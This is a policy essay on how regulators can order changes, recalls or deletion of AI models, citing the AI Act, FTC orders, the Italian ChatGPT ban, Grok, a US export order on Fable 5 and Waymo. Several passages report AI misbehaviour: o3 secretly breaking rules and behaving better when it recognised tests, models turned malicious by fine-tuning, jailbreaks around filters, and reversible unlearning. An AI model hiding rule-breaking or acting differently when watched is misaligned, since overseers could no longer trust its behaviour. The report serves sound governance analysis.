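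Plans are more suitable for a high-risk system built on such a model. The software company could test every new version of M-4.1 on the same past loan applications, and adopt it only if errors do not increase and the gap between age groups stays below a set limit. The AI Act already allows this, since a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. But the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before accepting it, whereas most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own systems. A company could write a plan broad enough to permit almost any change, and an authority might not read it until someone complained.

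Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery for each patient. A second uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider follows its plan and releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then work less well, because their provider tested them with the old estimates. An update to a widely used language model could cause the same problem in thousands of products, and the AI company cannot test them all.

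The vehicle rules are therefore a better starting point for the models themselves. A regulator could require an AI company to register each release with fingerprints of the weights, default prompt and filters, and the name of the person who approved it. The company would run a fixed set of tests, tell its business customers what had changed, and keep the old version available while those customers ran their own tests. Many AI companies already offer dated versions to business customers, though the companies decide when to retire those versions.

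Under such rules, the unauthorised edit to Grok would have shown up as a mismatch between the register and the running service. The GPT-4o update might still have passed, because OpenAI wasn't testing for flattery at the time. Regulators would have to add tests as new faults came to light, as OpenAI did afterwards.

They would also have to decide which prompt edits to register. A company may change its prompts several times a day, and most edits are as harmless as an update to a car's music player. But a prompt can't be divided into harmless and critical parts, as a car can be into music player and brakes, because one sentence can affect every answer. The company could run a short set of automatic tests after every edit and register only the edits that change the results by more than a set amount. The tests would catch the bank's sentence about refunds only if one of them involved a customer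 who was owed money and had not asked for it.

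## Changes and withdrawals ordered by authorities

An authority with the right powers can order a company to fix a fault in its model, a decision the company would otherwise make itself. Suppose M-4.1, the model behind the bank's assistant, can output a woman's medical history because its training data included a leaked hospital file. She complains, and the data protection authority agrees that this has to stop. The authority must then decide how much to demand, and the AI company has to find a change that works.

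### From commitments to recall

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* gives the official text of the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The table starts with the mildest outcome.

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Binding commitments to reduce a risk | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers them during a structured dialogue |
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as supplying missing documentation | "Necessary and appropriate" |
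| Risk reduction | "Necessary and appropriate", and the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" |

If the Commission makes a provider's commitments binding, it can declare the matter closed. The other measures are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one risks the same fine as it would for breaking its duties under the Act.

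The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and Article 93 uses the same terms for models. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall means having the product returned, taken out of service or disabled. If customers use a model over the internet, the provider can do both by cutting off access from the EU. Cornelißen points out that a restriction could make only certain versions or functions unavailable there.

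Oddly, the text sets a stricter condition for risk reduction than for a recall, which doesn't expressly depend on an evaluation. EU courts would probably still expect the Commission to try milder measures first, because a recall is hard to justify as necessary if a filter would reduce the risk enough.

On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw, or even recall AI models" (Naharnet's *Get AI models 'under control', EU tells tech firms after hacks* (2026)). He did not announce any such action. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the unsettled question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does not, a recall could fail.

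National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk systems once the rules for those systems apply in December 2027. A financial supervisor that finds the bank's credit model in breach will then be able to order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models, which goes further than a recall. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a settlement announced in January 2021, the company agreed to delete those photos, the face data it had taken without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

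In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms. Its Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the algorithms it had derived from the data.

A company that only pays a fine keeps the product it built with the unlawful data, and the product may be worth more than the fine. Deleting the whole model removes that gain, and nobody has to work out which weights depend on which photo.

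Deletion is much harder to justify for a large general-purpose model. If the hospital file is 2,000 word fragments long, it makes up about one part in four billion of M-4.1's training data. Deleting the model would cut off every customer, including thousands of businesses that don't know the file exists. Large copyright cases have so far not led to the deletion of such models. When Anthropic settled with book authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of their books but not the models it had trained.

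Checking a deletion is also hard. An authority can require a sworn statement and look for the files, but it can't prove that no copy exists. The company may also have used the deleted model's answers to train a successor. The order against Everalbum covered models developed even partly with the photos, which arguably includes such a successor. But an inspector would need the successor's training records to find out whether it was trained on those answers.

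### Italy suspends ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, gave people too little information, produced false statements about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

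In April the Garante listed its conditions for restoring the service, and OpenAI restored it on 28 April. OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It said it could not yet correct false statements about people, and offered to erase them instead. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

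The suspension led OpenAI to make changes within a month, but these were mostly to web pages and forms. OpenAI said it could not fully resolve the complaint about the model's false statements about people, which was the one that concerned the model itself.

The block also disrupted programmers' work. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block. Output then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The most likely explanation is that many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

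### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photos of real people to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and would post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. California's attorney general sent xAI a formal demand to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission opened a case under its law on online platforms on 26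 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

Reuters reporters then tested the fix on photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling Grok that the person in the picture had not agreed. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January. Fewer such images were being posted publicly, but the chatbot would still make them in private. Indonesia and Malaysia had lifted their blocks on the basis of promises and changes. Testing with a few dozen prompts could have shown that these were incomplete.

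The EU also amended the AI Act, through the Digital Omnibus, to ban AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the restricted version, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

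The Commerce Department's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood the concern to be a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, but the government published no evidence against it at the time.

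The department used export control law, which limits what American companies may send abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which officials can use to tell one company, confidentially and without warning, that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

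Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the order. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It also treated use of the model as an export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends text and gets text back, and never receives the weights. The department had explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

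The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model by collecting its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. The essay answers this well by pointing out that engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

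The controls ended on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the controls. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (the risk that the models would reach the wrong users).

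The order stopped the model quickly but was a poor fit for the stated problem. It targeted foreigners, but Anthropic shut out Americans too rather than try to sort customers by nationality. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, anyone looking for them could have used one of those models instead. None of the three published commitments required a change to the model's weights.

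The order also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. A European bank whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost the assistant overnight, with no one to appeal to in its own country. Some European lawmakers called the power to issue such an order a "kill switch". A bank can prepare by keeping a second model ready, but Greenberg Traurig warn that a substitute needs its own checks before customers use it. They also advise tracing every product that might call the suspended model. This is useful for regulators too, because when software switches to another model automatically, it can be unclear which model is running.

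### Waymo and the freeways

Officials can impose much narrower restrictions when they can clearly define where a danger arises. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

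According to the same article, Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is a reason not to take the cars off every road, but it doesn't show how well they handle a closed freeway, a situation too rare to affect the average much.

Waymo issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix at the end of November (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Such a recall usually means a software update, and the cars stay with their owner. The term for this under the EU's AI Act would be "corrective action."

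An update may not fix the fault. In November 2025 the school district of Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those cases came after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to solve the problem. The district could tell because its buses carry cameras. An authority that orders a change to a chatbot rarely has such direct evidence of whether the change worked. It also can't keep a general-purpose model out of a risky setting the way it can keep a driverless car off freeways.

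### Ways to repair a model

When an order requires a result, engineers have to use one of a few methods to achieve it. The costs below are rough estimates for M-4.1, the bank's 200-billion-weight model.

| Change | Time | Cost | Main weakness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | Almost nothing | The model may not follow it | One sentence can affect every answer |
| Filter | Hours to weeks | From about 1% more computing per reply | Determined users find ways around it | Blocks some harmless requests |
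| Fine-tuning | Days | From about $10 of chip time, plus staff and testing | Often hides an ability without removing it | Can change unrelated behaviour |
| Unlearning | Days to weeks | Similar to fine-tuning | Further training can bring the information back | Can damage related knowledge |
| Retraining | Months | About $14 million of chip time | Someone has to find every copy of the data | Produces a new model with faults of its own |

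**Prompts and filters.** Within an hour, the AI company could stop M-4.1 from reciting the woman's medical history by blocking every reply that contains her name. In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the service broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter makes the service less useful to other people with the same name, because it also blocks replies that mention them. It also fails if a user asks for the history of "the patient in bed 12" and the reply doesn't name her.

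Filters that classify conversations by meaning work better. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a pair of filter models on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, and the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. A 2026 version by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues needed roughly 1% more computing and wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests, which would be about ten a day for a bank that receives 20,000.

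These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the protected models but does not claim that its filters are complete. It says that some users find Fable's safeguards too broad, that someone will probably eventually find a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request, and that nobody can currently achieve perfect resistance. No company would know how to comply with an order to prevent every jailbreak.

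**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning can change a behaviour sharply and cheaply. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the share of cases in which it secretly broke a rule or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and behaved better when it recognised this. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and an authority that used an obvious test to check compliance would overestimate it.

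Some damage from fine-tuning is easy to reverse. Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, but Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in such a model. Even the bank's larger run on 5,000 exchanges would take only about five chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or $10 at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Most of the cost would come from writing the examples and testing the result.

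**Unlearning.** Unlearning is meant to remove the woman's medical history from M-4.1, whereas fine-tuning would train the model to refuse to recite it. Engineers typically train the model to do badly on her medical file while keeping its performance on other text. It is hard to know whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

Much of the information usually stays in the model. Zora Che and colleagues (2025) could undo the best unlearning methods they tested within 16 steps of further training. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that when the methods also tried to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After the researchers compressed those models to 4 bits per weight, the figure rose to 83%. An AI company could therefore obey the order, then unintentionally restore the woman's history by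 compressing the model to save memory. The authority should have every version tested, including the compressed one that customers get.

Weak unlearning may be enough if the weights never leave the company and customers cannot fine-tune the model. The woman mainly needs to keep strangers from getting her history by asking the model for it, and a filter can catch much of what remains. Weak unlearning would not be enough for a model whose weights anyone can download.

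**Retraining.** The thorough solution is to remove the hospital file from the data and train again. M-4.1 took about 10²⁵ operations:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, retraining the model would cost about $14 million and take 29 days on 10,000 chips. The company would then have to repeat the later fine-tuning and all its tests. Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) propose partly scrambling the weights after unlearning, then training the scrambled model to imitate the unlearned one. In small models, this was about as hard to undo as full retraining and took 60 to 80% as much computing.

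Retraining is most useful for removing dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training and caused no noticeable loss of other abilities. The models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it, far more than models treated with unlearning methods withstood. They could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model with web search would need further protection.

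Spending $14 million to remove one file would be disproportionate in the woman's case. The authority could order a filter at once and unlearning within weeks, and require the company to leave the file out of the next model it trains from scratch. Leaving the file out costs almost nothing if someone records the requirement. The order should also include a test of what else changed, because a company under a deadline has a strong incentive to choose the method that stops the complaint fastest and little incentive to look for side effects.

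### Labels as a change of design

Some orders apply to a whole industry in advance. Since 2 August 2026, certain systems in the EU have had to disclose that a user is dealing with AI and when it has generated or altered content, as Foo summarises in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Makers of generators have to mark text, images, sound and video so that software can detect their origin. The Digital Omnibus gave generators already on the market a few more months to do this. Regulators can act against companies that fail to label synthetic content, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). In China, rules in force since September 2025 require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data.

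Adding a hidden mark to content, unlike adding a visible label, changes how the generator works. Google's SynthID-Text, for example, uses a secret key to influence the choice between words that the model rates as similarly likely, such as "cheap" and "inexpensive". One choice reveals nothing, but over several hundred words a detector with the key can detect that the choices fit the key far more often than chance would allow. A two-line answer about overdraft fees offers too few choices to carry a reliable mark. Google tried this method on nearly 20 million Gemini replies in 2024, and users rated marked and unmarked replies about equally.

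Few companies adequately marked AI-generated images before they had to. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 and found adequate hidden marks in 38% and visible labels for deepfakes in 18%. Hidden marks can also be removed. In the same year, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented UnMarker, a tool that attacks hidden marks in images without information about how they work. It reduced detection to 43% for the most resistant of the seven marking methods they tested.

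Mandatory labels therefore help identify AI output from people who have no reason to hide its origin, which is probably most AI output. They do little to expose fraudsters, and a missing mark could even mislead people into trusting a forged picture. With open-weight generators, the user may not need a special tool to avoid the mark. The original code for Stable Diffusion added its mark in a separate step, which anyone could switch off by deleting one line.

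### Copies that no recall can reach

Recalls have the same difficulty with open weights. A provider that runs the model itself can disable it for everyone in minutes, as Anthropic did. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider has no list of who has them and cannot disable the copies. The copies work without an internet connection, and their owners may have altered them.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data came. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason. Other users had already saved the files, and a replacement copy soon appeared on the same site.

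Authorities can still reduce the number of users by ordering the provider to stop offering the file, asking hosting platforms to remove copies, and forbidding companies they supervise to use the model. The ban on supervised companies is the most effective measure, because authorities can find a company such as a bank, check its audits and act against its licence. Removal from the main platforms also stops casual users, who are unlikely to search for a copy elsewhere. These measures don't stop a criminal who already has the file. The provider can also publish a corrected version, but people who want the fault will keep the old one.

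An authority also has to be clear about what it is blocking. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them at home, but this didn't undermine the order, because a model running on a user's own computer sends no data to China. The same order would have achieved very little if the Garante had objected to the model's abilities.

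For dangerous abilities, then, the decision made before release matters most. Data filtering of the kind O'Brien and colleagues tested is more useful than any power to recall a model, because it still protects people after the provider has lost control of the weights.

### Political misuse and the courts

A government that can order a company to remove instructions for cyberattacks can use the same methods to remove criticism of itself. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. The same technical work can remove a recipe for a nerve agent or an account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

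Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often and made more factual errors. Some of this may not result from direct orders, because much of the Chinese text available for training has already been censored. Open weights make it harder to censor a model and, for the same reason, harder to recall a dangerous one. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had avoided, and published the result.

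Under the AI Act, the Commission's orders must concern a provider's duties or a systemic risk, so it cannot lawfully issue one just because it dislikes a model's opinions. But "systemic risk" includes harm to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and an official could stretch those words to cover unwelcome political content. As a further safeguard, the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The authority must state its reasons and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though in an emergency it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts and ask them to suspend it until they rule.

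American export controls give companies limited means to challenge an order. Congress exempted the controls from the general law under which courts review agencies' decisions, although companies can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. If a case reaches a judge, Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 756.3* allows the government to submit classified evidence that the other side never sees, and the same paragraph states that it creates no right to review. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public letter explaining a working jailbreak would show any reader how to use it. But that risk does not explain why Anthropic itself received no specific account of the problem it was supposed to solve.

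Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute, with clear rules and technical facts. Europe's procedure is closer to this, but slower. It has an emergency exception because ten working days is a long time if a model is helping people attack hospitals. However, an official who wanted to avoid a hearing would be tempted to call everything an emergency. It would help if urgent orders expired quickly, for example after two weeks, unless the authority had shown its evidence to a judge.

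Without such a rule, a temporary order can end before any court examines it. The company Legion Legaltech filed a lawsuit against the Fable order on 23 June, according to Harvard Law Review. Seven days later, the government withdrew the controls but still threatened to reimpose them.
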